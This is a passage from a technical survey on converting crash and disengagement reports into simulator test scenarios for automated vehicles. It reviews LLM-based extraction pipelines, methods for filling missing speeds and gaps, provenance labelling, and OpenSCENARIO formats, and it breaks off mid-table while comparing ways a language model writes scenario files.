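Safa and colleagues published the most complete recent example in February 2026. It takes both the text and the sketch of a CIREN case as input and represents them in an extension of Scenic that describes a situation in everyday terms, without coordinates. The right-hand column below shows roughly how the Volkswagen crash fits this form.

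| Part | What the model fills in | The Volkswagen crash |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Weather, from seven terms or "not mentioned"; day, night or "not mentioned" | Cloudy, day |
| Road network | Road type, directions of travel, lanes, markings, signs | Straight, two directions, two lanes, broken line |
| Actors | For each vehicle, its type, its behavior and its position and heading relative to something else | Two cars, the second in front and heading the opposite way |
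| Oracle | The sections of the California Vehicle Code that a vehicle broke, with a description | Driving on the wrong side |

The prompt contains the form's grammar, lists of permitted terms and worked examples that pair a sketch and summary with the correct answer. It takes the model through a series of narrow choices, such as picking a weather term from the list, and requires each answer to be based on the sketch, the summary or the relevant traffic rule. The model may add a term if nothing on the list fits.

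The same model then checks its draft field by field against the sketch, the summary and the rules. It corrects any mismatches, such as a wrong lane count or weather the report doesn't mention, and returns only the corrected form. A template written by the researchers, with one variant for each of four road types, converts the form into a Scenic program. The software inserts default values where the report gives none.

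The researchers wrote the correct form by hand for 50 cases and compared it with the output of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The model's accuracy was 100 percent for the environment and the road, 98 percent for the oracle and 97 percent for the actors. (The paper's abstract swaps the last two figures.) Safa and colleagues attribute most of the errors to unclear sketches and qualitative legal wording. Some sketches had ambiguous arrows or cluttered paths, which made it hard to tell how a vehicle had moved. The legal wording caused the oracle errors because it is hard to turn into a precise condition. For instance, a rule that forbids following another car more closely than is "reasonable" doesn't give a distance.

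These figures are high partly because the choices are coarse. It is easier to classify a road correctly as straight, curved or a junction than to give the radius of its curve. The scores also can't be counts of fully correct cases, since 97 percent of 50 is 48.5. A case with one wrong field out of several probably earned most of the credit, although one wrong field, such as a reversed heading, can ruin a scenario. Safa and colleagues describe the agreement between their human annotators as high but give no figure for it. Instead they cite a value of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement, from the study of TARGET, the earlier system that theirs extends.

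### SAFE and two systems named TRACE

Luo and colleagues evaluated their SAFE pipeline with a stricter count, also on 50 CIREN reports with sketches. The pipeline uses GPT-4o, which reads each report twice. The first reading identifies only the road type, the number of cars and their directions. Software then fetches a prompt and a worked example for that road type, because instructions about on-ramps, for example, confuse the model when the report describes a straight road. The second reading fills in the form, and a self-check follows each reading.

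Luo and colleagues scored a random quarter of the reports, counting a category as correct only if every field in it was. SAFE got 93.8 percent for the road, 100 percent for the environment and 80.0 percent for the actors. With about 13 reports in the sample, one more error lowers a score by nearly 8 points, so the difference from the Extended Scenic figures may come largely from the scoring and the small sample. In one error, SAFE recorded a Jeep Grand Cherokee as a sedan, which would hardly change most tests. In another, a low-resolution sketch led it to reverse a car's direction of travel, which produced a different event.

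They also tested the pipeline with parts removed. Without the prompts tailored to the road type, accuracy on the actors fell from 80 to 18 percent, with the same model and reports. When they removed the self-check as well, accuracy on the actors stayed at 18 percent, and the share of reports with every field correct rose from 10.3 to 12.8 percent. The tailored prompts therefore accounted for most of the accuracy on the actors, and the results give little evidence that the self-check helped. It may help more when the first draft is good, but the experiment didn't remove it on its own. A model that misreads an arrow once is also likely to misread it again when it checks its answer.

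SAFE produced 521 test runs from the 50 reports, across two simulators and three driving systems, and about 159 of the runs ended in a violation. There are many more runs than reports partly because SAFE puts the system under test in the place of each vehicle in turn. With one driving system held fixed, SAFE reproduced an average of 15 of the 50 crashes, compared with 3 for LCTGen, an earlier method that generates traffic from a text description.

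Luo and three co-authors first posted SAFE in February 2025 under the name TRACE, and renamed it in a revision that November. The 2025 version made 290 scenarios from 50 reports, and 127 of those scenarios ended in collisions. The TRACE and SAFE results come from one line of work, so they don't confirm each other independently.

A different group's unrelated system, also called *TRACE* (Salsabil and Elbaum, 2026), rebuilds the actual road where a crash happened. It starts from police reports that analysts have standardized for NHTSA's database of fatal crashes. Each record has between 1,000 and 1,500 coded fields, including the coordinates, so the software can look up most facts instead of interpreting a narrative.

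The software uses the coordinates to find the site on OpenStreetMap, a free online map. It converts that part of the map into OpenDRIVE, the standard file format for roads, and checks that the distances between five sample points have stayed the same. A language model then works backward from the reported speeds, angles and sequence of events to choose a starting position for each car from those the road allows. If a car ends up off the road or pointing the wrong way, the software sends the error to the model and prompts it again, up to a set number of times.

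TRACE turned 52 of 100 randomly chosen reports into working scenarios. It failed on 17 because it can't represent bridges and tunnels, on 10 because the record was incomplete, and on 8 because the crash location didn't make sense. Another 13 scenarios ran but didn't end in a collision. The part of the method that handles the road should also work with the coordinates in California's new system-failure reports. The rest doesn't carry over, because those reports lack the vehicles' movements and TRACE discards any record without them.

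### Details that nobody wrote down

The accuracy figures for SoVAR, SAFE and the Extended Scenic pipeline all come from reports of crashes by human drivers. Trained investigators wrote those reports to explain the crash. A typical one has a paragraph or more on the road, the vehicles and the sequence of events, whereas a disengagement narrative is often a single sentence. A model that scores 97 percent on crash reports can find facts that are present, but that score doesn't measure how it behaves when they are missing.

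Even the forms suit collisions better than takeovers, as a comparison with situations from the previous sections shows.

| Situation | Extended Scenic | SAFE | SoVAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car cuts in from the next lane | The model may have to add a term | No term for changing lanes | "Change lane" |
| A parked van blocks the lane | "Static", in front of the ego vehicle | No term for standing still | "Stop" |
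| A child rides a scooter in a circle | Cars and trucks only, unless the model adds a type | Five kinds of motor vehicle | A pedestrian who walks or crosses |

SAFE's form has no option for the cut-in, because it only allows a vehicle to move forward, turn left or turn right. A model that follows the form has to record the cut-in as one of these, and "move forward" makes the dangerous part of the event look like ordinary driving.

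A more serious defect is that some fields don't allow the answer "unknown". In the Extended Scenic grammar the weather can be "not mentioned", but the number of lanes must be a positive whole number. SAFE's published form doesn't offer "not mentioned" for any field. This rarely matters for CIREN reports, which usually describe the conditions. But a narrative such as "driver took over when a vehicle cut in" doesn't describe the road, so a model has to make one up to complete either form. Guo and colleagues treat a missing detail as a sign that it wasn't important to the crash. This is reasonable for an investigator's report but wrong for a disengagement report, where the driver may have left out the most important fact.

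Researchers sometimes ask a language model to invent parts of a scenario. In *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, Parashar and Fan (2026) use federal crash reports for automated vehicles. They began with 2,295 crashes, dropped 384 because the companies had redacted the narratives, and kept 235 in which both vehicles were going straight or turning. They sorted these into 20 groups and built one scenario for each group. GPT-5.2 first rewrites a narrative so that the simulator can reproduce it, then turns it into parameters.

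In one of the groups, the narratives had no useful information about the crash, but the model still wrote a plausible scenario. In it, the automated vehicle enters an intersection on a permissive signal on "an evening in 2023". Another car runs its signal, speeds up and then brakes hard in the middle, and the two collide at a right angle. Parashar and Fan present this as a strength, because it gives them a test for a type of crash that they would otherwise have to skip. It is a strength for a developer who wants varied tests, but anyone who came across the scenario in a test suite "based on real crashes" would mistake the signal and the sudden braking for facts.

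Seventeen of the 20 scenarios reportedly match all their labels, which record the road type, the two movements and whether there was a work zone. Matching these four labels doesn't guarantee that a scenario represents the event correctly. In one of the 17, the automated vehicle goes straight through an intersection in the rewritten narrative but turns left in the label.

Stronger language models will reduce some of these errors. GPT-4 with a plain prompt already recognized collision types that AC3R's rules could not, and a model with better vision might have read the arrows that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had trouble with. A good reader can work out what happened from a phrase like "crossing the double yellow line".

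Extraction reaches its limit when two different events could have produced the same sentence. EasyMile's "collision hazard", for example, could have been a child or a plastic bag, and a model can only guess which is more common. If 95 out of 100 such stops were for harmless objects, a model that always answered "harmless" would be right 95 percent of the time but would never produce the test with the child. A more capable model would make better guesses about the average case and write them up more convincingly, which would make the guesses harder to spot.

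The best argument for asking a large model for the cars' starting positions, as Salsabil and Elbaum do, is that such models have learned a great deal about how traffic behaves. Their method works because the record gives the place where the cars collided, and a bad guess about where they started will usually make them miss each other there. Disengagements seldom involve a collision, so nobody could refute the starting position a model returned.

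Information can still come from outside the narrative, such as a map or a weather archive, but the extraction step should keep it separate. A simple way is to give every field one of three labels:

- **Stated:** the model copies the words that support the value, and an ordinary program confirms that those words occur in the narrative.
- **Inferred:** the value follows from something in the text, and the model gives the reason, as with the double yellow line.
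- **Unknown:** the field stays empty until a later step fills it from another source or with a range.

The check on copied words catches quotations that the model made up, but not a real quotation attached to the wrong car. A person still has to read the inferred values, which should be few in a one-sentence report.

Testers also need to measure how often a model invents details, because the usual accuracy scores can miss this. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't account for objects the model added. One test is to delete the sentence about the weather or the lanes from complete crash reports and count how often the model still fills in that field. If it often does, its results on short disengagement narratives are unreliable, even if it scored well on the full reports.

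## Filling in what the report leaves out

After extraction, most fields of a disengagement report are still labeled "unknown", and a simulator can't start until every field has a value. A person or a program has to pick the speed, the gap and the road. When the narrative is one sentence long, these choices largely determine how hard the test is.

### One sentence, three tests

The narrative "Test driver took over when a car cut in," invented for this example, gives an actor and a maneuver. A tester might assume that the other car cuts in 12 m ahead of the ego vehicle at a constant 10 m/s, and that the software takes 0.5 s to react. The ego vehicle's speed would still be unspecified.

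The closing speed Δv is the ego vehicle's speed minus the other car's. During the reaction time t, the gap g shrinks by Δv·t. The ego vehicle then has a distance of g − Δv·t in which to lose its closing speed, and braking at a steady rate a uses up Δv²/(2a). Setting the two distances equal gives the braking that just avoids contact:

a = Δv² / (2(g − Δv·t))

| Ego speed | Closing speed | Time to collision | Braking needed | Difficulty |
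|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 5 m/s | 2.4 s | 1.3 m/s² | Easy |
| 20 m/s | 10 m/s | 1.2 s | 7.1 m/s² | Near the tire limit |
| 23 m/s | 13 m/s | 0.9 s | 15.4 m/s² | Impossible by braking |

Most cars can brake at roughly 8 to 10 m/s² on dry asphalt, and less in the rain. Almost any software passes the first test, only software that reacts quickly and brakes hard passes the second, and braking can't prevent the collision in the third. The sentence in the report is equally consistent with all three. The second and third tests differ by 3 m/s, or about 7 mph, which is a small error when the narrative gives no speed.

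UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on highways, also separates such cases by setting conditions under which a system must avoid a cut-in crash. In the text on the legal research site Lexploria, the other car must be slower than the ego vehicle, its sideways movement must be visible for at least 0.72 s, and the time to collision must meet a threshold of the closing speed divided by 12 m/s², plus 0.35 s. This is the formula above, rearranged, with braking of 6 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.35 s. If the 12 m gap applies at the regulation's reference point, the thresholds for the three tests are about 0.77, 1.18 and 1.43 s. A system would then have to avoid the first two crashes but not the third, though in the second the time to collision meets the threshold by less than 0.02 s.

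### Defaults and ranges

The simplest method is to use a fixed default value. When a report omits a speed, the Extended Scenic pipeline of Safa and colleagues inserts 10 m/s so that every scenario will run. Txt2Sce also falls back on default speeds. In the cut-in, both cars would then drive at 10 m/s and the gap would stay at 12 m. There would be no conflict, so even a car without brakes would pass the test.

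Another of their defaults errs in the opposite direction. If the extracted form gives no heading for the other car, the converter makes it oncoming, because Safa and colleagues consider that the riskiest arrangement. Given the phrase "cut in", a language model would probably record that both cars were going the same way, but if it left the field blank, the converter would turn the cut-in into a head-on encounter.

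Defaults do little harm when the value hardly affects the outcome. The pipeline uses a Lincoln MKZ as the ego vehicle unless the report names another, and a tester can check whether that matters by swapping the model and rerunning the test. Defaults are more of a problem for speeds and gaps, because a default covers only one arbitrary value among the many that could fit the report.

A range is better if it includes the hard cases. Safa and colleagues replace the base speed of 10 m/s with draws between 8 and 12 m/s. If both cars' speeds vary this way, the worst draw has the ego vehicle at 12 m/s and the other car at 8. With the same gap and reaction time, the ego vehicle must brake at 16/(2(12 − 2)), or 0.8 m/s², which is gentle. In about half the draws, the ego vehicle is the slower car and the gap grows. Safa and colleagues generate 2,000 variations of each scenario, and all 2,000 of this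 one would be easy. The method worked better on their crash reports, where a car that crosses the centerline causes a conflict at almost any speed.

If the tester instead varied the ego speed from 10 to 25 m/s, they could find the speed at which the result changes from pass to fail. Software that reacts in 0.5 s and brakes at 8 m/s² avoids the crash at speeds up to about 20.4 m/s. The tester can report that limit without knowing how fast the original vehicle was going.

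A distribution adds probabilities to the range, and it matters where those probabilities come from. ScenicNL (Elmaaroufi and colleagues) has a language model play three crash reconstruction experts, who list what a report omits and then debate the answers. Where the report gives no answer, the model proposes a distribution, and it can use a narrower one to show greater confidence. For a cyclist's speed, it proposed a normal distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1.

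Scenic measures speed in meters per second, so about 95 percent of the simulated cyclists ride at between 8 and 12 m/s. Ten m/s is 36 km/h, faster than most people cycle in a city, and a rider at 5 m/s would almost never appear. The distribution describes the model's uncertainty and isn't based on measurements of cyclists. If a driving system failed in 3 percent of the draws, that figure would not estimate how often it would fail on the road.

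### Solving for the reported outcome

Crash reports narrow down the missing values further, because those values must lead to the crash. In SoVAR, Guo and colleagues write this requirement as a list of conditions and give them to Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying all of them at once. Each vehicle must start in its reported lane, carry out its reported actions in order, and hold a constant speed no higher than the speed limit. Both vehicles must also reach the collision area at the same moment, so one condition sets their total travel times equal.

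Guo and colleagues ran this method three times on each of 150 reports, using a different road each time, and reproduced the reported collision in about 83 percent of the 450 runs. Many solutions usually fit one report, so Z3 may return different speeds from one run to the next. The researchers count this as an advantage because it produces varied tests, but each solution shows only one way the crash could have happened. Because the speeds are constant, no solution can represent a driver who braked before the impact, as many do.

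Disengagement reports seldom include a collision, so the tester has to supply an outcome to solve for. The tester can assume that the takeover was justified and the crash avoidable. If "justified" means that the software needed to brake at more than 3 m/s², and "avoidable" means less than 8 m/s², the cut-in formula gives an ego speed between about 17.1 and 20.4 m/s. This range is useful for a test, but the tester chose both limits. Six of the 30 takeovers on the Munich route were not caused by a fault, and a solver using these assumptions would turn a nervous driver's takeover into a near-crash.

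### Searching for the most dangerous values

Search methods look for the worst that could have happened instead of trying to find out what did. *Diverse Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Automated Vehicles* (2026) treats the unknown parameters as a vector and looks for vectors that maximize a measure of danger, within set limits and subject to the vehicles' dynamics. The search returns several different maxima, which give the tester different kinds of dangerous cases.

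The limits largely determine what such a search finds. In the cut-in, a search that maximizes the required braking will push the ego speed to the top of its range. At 34 m/s, or 76 mph, the ego vehicle closes the gap before its software reacts, and the formula gives infinite braking. We learn nothing about the software when it fails that test. *CrashDojo* (Jing, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier methods that guard against this by looking for a collision-free path after constructing a crash, or by comparing the software with a careful and competent reference driver. It adds that failing to find a safe response doesn't prove that none existed.

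A search can also change the event itself. Jing and colleagues, whose system creates dangerous traffic around the planning software under test, point out that a lead car braking and a neighboring car cutting in may both lead to contact but call for different responses. A search rewarded only for contact may drift from one to the other. CrashDojo therefore fixes the actor, the maneuver and its timing before the run starts, and lets only the other car's detailed motion adapt, within limits such as a maximum braking of 6 m/s².

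Within such limits, a search is a good way to find weaknesses. It shows whether any version of the reported event makes the software fail, but not how likely that version is.

### Drawing from measured traffic

Missing values can be taken from real driving instead of guessed. In a master's thesis from Gothenburg, Arsule and Shinde (2026) present a method that finds cut-ins in 60 recordings from highD, a dataset of motorway traffic. For each pair of vehicles, it computes the gap, the time to collision and the deceleration needed to avoid a crash. This needed deceleration is usually calculated with the formula above, leaving out the reaction time. For the cut-in at 20 m/s, that gives 4.2 m/s², compared with 7.1 m/s² from the full formula.

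A tester with a collection of recorded cut-ins should take the speeds and the gap from the same recording. Drawing them separately can pair the smallest gap in the data with the largest closing speed, a combination that perhaps never occurred. The recordings should also come from roads similar to the one in the report, because motorway cut-ins are a poor guide to those on a city street.

Jing and colleagues sort recorded events by maneuver, road type and traffic, and use each group's typical intensity to adjust how strongly the simulated car presses toward contact. To handle groups with little data, they give each group's own value a weight of n/(n + 30), where n is the number of events in the group. On a logarithmic scale, 10 events move the setting a quarter of the way from the wider group's value to the group's own, and 90 events move it three quarters of the way. They leave the setting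 unchanged where the data can't support a comparison.

Sampling from measured data still biases the tests toward ordinary, easy cut-ins, because most recorded cut-ins caused no concern, while a disengagement report describes a case where somebody took over. Keeping only the samples that need hard braking makes the tests harder, but the tester then has to choose a threshold again, as with the solver.

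### Choosing the road

The old California form gives a road type, such as "street" or "highway", but no location. The narrative helps narrow the choice of road. A car that cuts in usually comes from a neighboring lane in the same direction, which excludes an ordinary two-lane road with one lane each way. The road type also narrows the range of speeds. The ego vehicle's speed of 23 m/s is 51 mph, so the impossible version of the test shouldn't be set on a city street.

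When a report does name a place, software can look it up. *HASCO* (Jelačić, Gu and colleagues, 2026) extracts the place name from a news or police report, converts it to coordinates and downloads the road from OpenStreetMap. The method fails when the name is vague, and it failed on a report in Japanese because the lookup service couldn't resolve the location. Salsabil and Elbaum discard any report without coordinates, which would exclude every California disengagement report.

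Other researchers accept a substitute road:

- Safa and colleagues assign one of CARLA's ready-made towns to each type of road. Every intersection test takes place in the same town.
- Elmaaroufi and colleagues let the program pick a road at random. One of their reports places a collision at Clay and Kearny Streets in San Francisco, but their sample code picks any four-way intersection on the simulator's map.
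- Guo and colleagues go through the map for roads of the right type with enough lanes, and calculate new paths for each. Copying the old paths doesn't work. On a road twice as wide, a car that turns left along its original path ends up on the wrong side.
- LCTGen, the method from *Language Conditioned Traffic Generation* (2023), places the traffic on a compatible map.

Having a language model generate the road is riskier than using an existing one, where the lanes at least connect. According to Luo and colleagues, such models often lose the map's structure and produce unrealistic layouts.

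A substitute road changes the lane width, the curves, the sight lines and the room for swerving. The tester can check how much this matters by running the same cut-in on several roads that match the report. If the software passes on some and fails on others, the result depends on a road detail that the report leaves out.

### Twenty scenarios from 2,295 crashes

Parashar and Fan's study, published at MIT in June 2026, combines several of these methods. Its appendix includes the prompts and the rewritten narratives, so readers can see what the language models added.

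Parashar and Fan cut 2,295 federal crash records to 235, mostly to suit the simulator, MetaDrive. Removing records with redacted narratives left 1,911. They then kept only crashes whose movements MetaDrive reproduces easily, so they would have excluded a crash coded as a lane change.

They sorted the 235 crashes by template, a combination of road type, vehicle movements and whether there was a work zone. Of the 25 possible templates, 14 occurred in the data. One of them, with both vehicles going straight through an intersection and no work zone, accounted for 104 crashes, so picking records at random would have produced many near-copies of it. The 20 clusters used to build the scenarios cover 11 of the 14 templates.

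GPT-5.2 did the rest in three roles, which the paper calls agents. The first agent rewrote the narratives. Its prompt includes the real narratives as examples and an instruction to write "a new scenario" with the required attributes, so the result needn't describe any single crash. The prompt rules out head-on crashes and crashes in which another vehicle hits the ego vehicle from behind. It also lists the three things the simulator can make the other car do: brake suddenly, accelerate and then brake, or follow its path normally. In four of the 20 narratives, the other car speeds up and then brakes. This matches one of the simulator's settings, though a reader would take it for a driver's odd behavior.

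The agent had to invent the whole event for Cluster 3. The prompt specifies text that mimics a crash narrative, and several of the results contain the row of X's that marks a redacted detail. Readers cannot tell the invented narratives from the others by their wording.

The second agent turned each narrative into speeds, positions and a map. The ego vehicle followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. The third agent received the smallest gap between the two vehicles and the time it occurred, then changed speeds and starting positions to try to provoke a collision or erratic driving. It was instructed to keep the scenario consistent with the narrative.

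Four scenarios needed no tuning because the vehicles already came within 2 m of each other, the study's threshold for a collision. One round of tuning narrowed the gap in 14 of the other 16, left one unchanged and widened another from 3.6 to 8.0 m. The gap in cluster 3 fell from 22.8 to 5.3 m, but only one of the 16 gaps dropped below 2 m. Although all 20 narratives end in contact, only five of the scenarios do by this measure. A test need not end in a crash, since a different driver may avoid it, but the other 15 runs don't reproduce their narratives.

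Parashar and Fan count 17 scenarios as matching their templates, but in one of them, cluster 0, the automated vehicle turns left in the template and goes straight in the narrative. These maneuvers need different tests because they have different right-of-way rules and sight lines.

The narratives for clusters 2, 8, 18 and 19 also contradict their templates, and in cluster 18 the two vehicles have swapped movements. Parashar and Fan already count cluster 18 as a mismatch, so four of their 17 matches have a narrative that contradicts the template, and at most 13 of the 20 scenarios can match both. Where the two conflict, the template is the better guide because it comes from the coded fields of real records.

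The tests still found weaknesses. The driving model braked early and wavered behind cars that were no threat, and it often hit traffic cones. A developer can act on these findings whether or not the crashes happened as described.

### Recording where each value came from

*The Case for Negative Data* (2025) leaves the gaps unfilled. It says it is unclear whether simulations built from crash reports are realistic enough to support a safety claim, and instead retrieves the most similar report as text for a model that monitors the vehicle's safety. This adds no made-up speeds, but it doesn't produce a repeatable test.

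A tester who does build the scenario should record the origin of every value. The extraction step used the labels "stated", "inferred" and "unknown". By the time the scenario runs, nothing can be unknown, so three other labels work better:

- **Reported:** the narrative or the form gives the value.
- **Inferred:** the value follows from something reported, sometimes with the help of an outside record, such as a weather archive for the reported time and place.
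- **Invented:** everything else, including defaults, random draws, solver results and values from other people's driving.

The cut-in at 20 m/s would have this record:

| Field | Value | Label | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other road user | Car | Reported | "a car" |
| Maneuver | Moves into the ego lane | Reported | "cut in" |
| Lanes | At least two in the same direction | Inferred | A cut-in usually starts in a neighboring lane |
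| Road | A section of the simulator's map | Invented | Matching number of lanes |
| Other car's speed | 10 m/s | Invented | Tester's assumption |
| Gap | 12 m | Invented | Tester's assumption |
| Ego speed | 20 m/s | Invented | One of three values tried |
| Braking needed | 7.1 m/s² | Invented | Calculated from the values above and a reaction time of 0.5 s |

The last row follows the general rule that a calculated value gets the weakest label among its inputs, because an exact formula doesn't make an invented gap more reliable.

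The record should distinguish missing facts from contradicted ones. Jing and colleagues mark each check "pass", "fail" or "insufficient evidence", and a failure outweighs missing evidence when they combine checks. By this standard, the ego vehicle's movement in cluster 0 is a failure, and the scenario needs correcting before anyone runs it. A speed missing from a one-line narrative is only insufficient evidence, and the scenario can use a range of speeds instead.

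If a model rewrites the narrative, the tester should keep both versions and check the finished scenario against the original. Tuning should never change a reported value. The record should include the range and random seed for each random draw, and the old value, new value and goal of the tuning for each tuned value.

Testers should also set the invented values before they run the new software. Otherwise they may unintentionally choose a gap between vehicles that the new version happens to handle. If they change a value later, they should treat the result as a new test and keep both on record.

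Jelačić and colleagues, whose system fills in details such as the size of "a truck", call the result "a probabilistic reconstruction rather than a forensic reproduction". The labels let a tester report a specific finding about the software, such as "the new version fails when a car cuts in 12 m ahead at a closing speed above 10 m/s", instead of claiming that it fails the reported cut-in, whose speeds and distances nobody wrote down.

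## Writing, running and judging the scenario

Once every field has a value and a label for its origin, the tester writes the values in a format a simulator accepts. The tester then checks that the simulated event happens as planned and applies the pass/fail rule to the software.

### Choosing a format

The standards association ASAM (2026) publishes two formats under the name OpenSCENARIO, which are separate standards developed in parallel, although their version numbers look like one sequence. OpenSCENARIO XML describes a storyboard in which actors carry out actions, such as a lane change, when triggers fire. It suits precise scenarios with fixed values, but a file can also declare parameters, so a test script can run it with many vehicle speeds.

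OpenSCENARIO DSL (domain-specific language) is a programming language. ASAM (2026) says it can express concrete, logical and abstract scenarios, together with checks and measures of test coverage. In an example from ASAM's *10.6 Triggers*, one statement allows a car any speed from 40 to 60 km/h. This suits a converted report, because most of its values are ranges, but a tool has to choose concrete values before a simulator can start. ASAM mentions generating XML files from DSL descriptions as one reason to keep the two standards aligned.

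Scenic also covers many concrete scenarios with one program, but it attaches probabilities to the values.

| | OpenSCENARIO XML | OpenSCENARIO DSL | Scenic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 1.4.0, May 2026 | 2.2.0, March 2026 | 3.0 in recent research |
| Best suited to | One exact scenario, or a few parameters to vary | Ranges and conditions, with checks | Random draws from distributions |
| Road | Reference to a road file | Abstract road description or a specific place | Reference to a road file |
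| Where it runs | esmini, CARLA, TIER IV's simulator, dSPACE's simulator and others | Simulators and test tracks, through tools that support the language | CARLA, among others |

Simulators may not support the newest version of OpenSCENARIO. According to ScenarioRunner's *OpenSCENARIO Support*, the tool that runs these files in CARLA covers only parts of version 1.0, from 2020. TIER IV's *OpenSCENARIO Support* describes a simulator for the open-source driving system Autoware that covers parts of version 1.2, from 2022. Neither can use the lane layers that version 1.4.0 added for roadworks, which would help with reports about construction zones. More recently, dSPACE's *Automotive Simulation Models 2026-A* announced a commercial product that runs OpenSCENARIO and OpenDRIVE files natively.

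Simulators can require incompatible ways of writing the same maneuver. For a lane change, ScenarioRunner accepts only a target lane relative to the car, such as "one lane to the left", while TIER IV's simulator accepts only an absolute lane number and rejects a relative one as a syntax error. A cut-in written as a lane-change action for one therefore won't work unchanged in the other. Both accept a prescribed path made of straight segments, so a tester who needs one file for both can write the cut-in that way. ASAM warns that two simulators may produce different results even when both accept the same file.

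### A cut-in in OpenSCENARIO XML

The RoadNetwork element of an OpenSCENARIO file gives the path of a separate file that describes the road, usually in OpenDRIVE, which ASAM (2026) lists at version 1.9.0. The scenario uses the road and lane numbers from that file. In OpenDRIVE, lanes to the right of the road's reference line have negative numbers that count outward. On a road with right-hand traffic and two lanes each way, −1 is the left lane and −2 the right lane.

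The fragment below sets up the easy cut-in from the previous section, with the ego vehicle at 15 m/s, the other car at 10 m/s and a gap of 12 m. It leaves out the file header, the vehicle definitions and the elements that enclose each part.

```xml
<!-- 1. The road is in a separate OpenDRIVE file -->
<RoadNetwork>
  <LogicFile filepath="two_lanes_each_way.xodr"/>
</RoadNetwork>

<!-- 2. Starting lane, position and speed of the ego vehicle -->
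<Private entityRef="Ego">
  <PrivateAction><TeleportAction><Position>
    <LanePosition roadId="1" laneId="-1" s="20"/>
  </Position></TeleportAction></PrivateAction>
  <PrivateAction><LongitudinalAction><SpeedAction>
    <SpeedActionDynamics dynamicsShape="step"
        dynamicsDimension="time" value="0"/>
    <SpeedActionTarget>
      <AbsoluteTargetSpeed value="15"/>
    </SpeedActionTarget>
  </SpeedAction></LongitudinalAction></PrivateAction>
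</Private>
<!-- OtherCar: same block, with laneId="-2", s="74.5", speed 10 -->

<!-- 3. OtherCar moves into lane -1 over 3 seconds... -->
<Event name="CutIn" priority="parallel" maximumExecutionCount="1">
  <Action name="MoveLeft"><PrivateAction><LateralAction>
    <LaneChangeAction>
      <LaneChangeActionDynamics dynamicsShape="linear"
          dynamicsDimension="time" value="3"/>
      <LaneChangeTarget>
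        <AbsoluteTargetLane value="-1"/>
      </LaneChangeTarget>
    </LaneChangeAction>
  </LateralAction></PrivateAction></Action>
  <!-- 4. ...when the gap to the ego vehicle drops below 12 m -->
  <StartTrigger><ConditionGroup>
    <Condition name="GapBelow12m" delay="0" conditionEdge="none">
      <ByEntityCondition>
        <TriggeringEntities triggeringEntitiesRule="any">
          <EntityRef entityRef="Ego"/>
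        </TriggeringEntities>
        <EntityCondition>
          <RelativeDistanceCondition entityRef="OtherCar"
              relativeDistanceType="longitudinal"
              freespace="true" rule="lessThan" value="12"/>
        </EntityCondition>
      </ByEntityCondition>
    </Condition>
  </ConditionGroup></StartTrigger>
</Event>
```

The attribute "s" is the distance along the road in meters. The ego vehicle starts at 20 m and the other car at 74.5 m. If both cars are 4.5 m long, the gap between them is 50 m, which gives the software some time to settle before the cut-in.

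The value 15 sets only the ego vehicle's starting speed. The tester then assigns the vehicle a controller so that the system under test drives it. If the tester forgets this step, the simulator may hold the car at 15 m/s, in which case the run doesn't test the software.

With freespace="true", the simulator measures the gap between the cars' outlines. With "false", it measures between their reference points, which ASAM's *6.3 Coordinate systems* places on the ground below the middle of the rear axle. For two cars 4.5 m long, a 12 m distance between rear axles leaves only 7.5 m between bumpers. By the braking formula in the previous section, the ego vehicle would then need to brake at 2.5 m/s² instead of 1.3. In the harder version, with the ego vehicle at 20 m/s, the required braking rises from 7.1 to 20 m/s², which no ordinary road car can reach, so the crash becomes unavoidable.

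The 3-second lane change is another invented value that affects the difficulty. If the software ignores the other car until that car is halfway across, it loses 1.5 seconds, and by then the gap has shrunk to 4.5 m.

### Why the trigger uses distance

In the fragment, the other car starts to move over when the ego vehicle comes within 12 m of it. At the planned speeds this happens after 7.6 seconds, so a trigger set to that time would produce the same event. The two triggers no longer match if a different software version approaches slightly faster or slower.

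| Ego speed | Gap at 7.6 s | Braking needed, clock trigger | Braking needed, 12 m trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 m/s | 19.6 m | 0.5 m/s² | 0.8 m/s² |
| 15 m/s | 12.0 m | 1.3 m/s² | 1.3 m/s² |
| 16 m/s | 4.4 m | 12.9 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² |

These figures again assume a reaction time of 0.5 s. With the clock trigger, a difference of 1 m/s turns a trivial test into an impossible one, so a tester comparing two software versions this way would give each a different test. The distance trigger keeps the tests similar, though the closing speed still varies with the ego speed. ASAM's *11.1 Cut-in* also uses a distance trigger, with a faster car changing lanes once it is 20 m past the ego vehicle.

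A tester can also fix the closing speed by setting the other car's speed relative to the ego vehicle's. esmini's *Scenario construction tips*, a guide to a free OpenSCENARIO player, includes a cut-in in which the other car drives 20 percent faster than the ego vehicle until it changes lanes. The tester has to end the link between the two speeds when the lane change starts. Otherwise, a car set to stay 5 m/s slower than the ego vehicle will slow down whenever the software brakes, and the gap will keep closing.

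Triggers can also depend on location. In GeoScenario, another scenario language, described in *Scenario Orchestration*, the writer places trigger points on the road, and a vehicle that reaches one sets off an action by another road user. This works well for a pedestrian waiting at the curb but less well for a moving car, which will have traveled further by the time a slow ego vehicle arrives. For two cars meeting at an intersection, OpenSCENARIO has an action that adjusts one car's speed so that both arrive together, but neither ScenarioRunner nor TIER IV's simulator supports it.

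### Compiling a language model's output

The fragment is only a small part of a complete file, and a language model that writes the whole file directly usually makes mistakes. Jelačić and colleagues measured this while developing HASCO. They collected 40 accident reports in eight languages from news articles, legal blogs and police logs, and had GPT-5 mini convert them in three ways.

First, the model wrote the XML itself. Second, it wrote a Python script that used a library for generating OpenSCENARIO files. Third, it listed the actors, their starting positions and the events in a fixed structure. Software checked that list for consistency (for example, that every actor in an event exists) and compiled it into XML using fixed rules that also smoothed the path of each lane change.

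Each method ran with and without a "judge", an extra language model call that compared a log of the scenario's events with the report and sent back criticism. People and the judge then rated the results. In the table, a scenario counts as usable if it showed the right main event, even if it needed some manual correction.

| What the model wrote | Files that ran | Files that ran, with judge | Usable | Usable, with judge |
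|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSCENARIO XML | 5% | 7.5% | 0% | 0% |
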